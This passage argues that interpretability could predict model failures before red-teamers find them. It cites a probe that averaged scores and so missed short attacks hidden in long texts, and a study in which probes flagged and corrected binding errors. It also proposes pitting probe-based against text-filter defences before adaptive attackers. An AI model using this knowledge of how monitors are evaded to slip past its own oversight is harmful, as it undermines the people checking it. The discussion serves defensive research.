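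The argument for understanding mechanisms would become much stronger if researchers could predict failures before testers found them. They could examine a new model's internals, list the kinds of input that will make it fail, and seal the list until red-teamers have finished. Gemini 4 Argon would have been a good test case, because it withstood three weaker attackers but not Argon itself. If researchers had identified its weaknesses from its internals in advance, the developers would have learned about problems that their clean test results had missed.

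People can already make such predictions about very simple systems. Anyone who knew that Google's simple probe averaged its scores could have predicted that it would miss a short attack in a long text. *Legible Failures* (2026) takes a modest step toward this for language models. It trained a probe to detect when a model would confuse which details in a text belong together. Without further training, the probe flagged errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested when the texts had new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interference. Using the probe to adjust a model's internal activity when the probe disagreed with the model's output raised accuracy on all eight models in that experiment. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the internal state changed the answer. But the task was narrow, and no attacker was trying to mislead the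 probe.

The view that developers need not understand the inside of the model would gain support if they could forecast attack success rates from behaviour alone, and the forecasts held when better attackers or new conditions appeared. It would also gain support if filters that only read text kept performing as well as probes trained on the same data. To compare the two directly, one team could defend an agent with a probe and another could defend the same agent with a text filter, while attackers who know both designs try to get past them. If the probe took far more effort to beat, developers would have a good reason to look inside the model even before anyone can explain most of what happens there.
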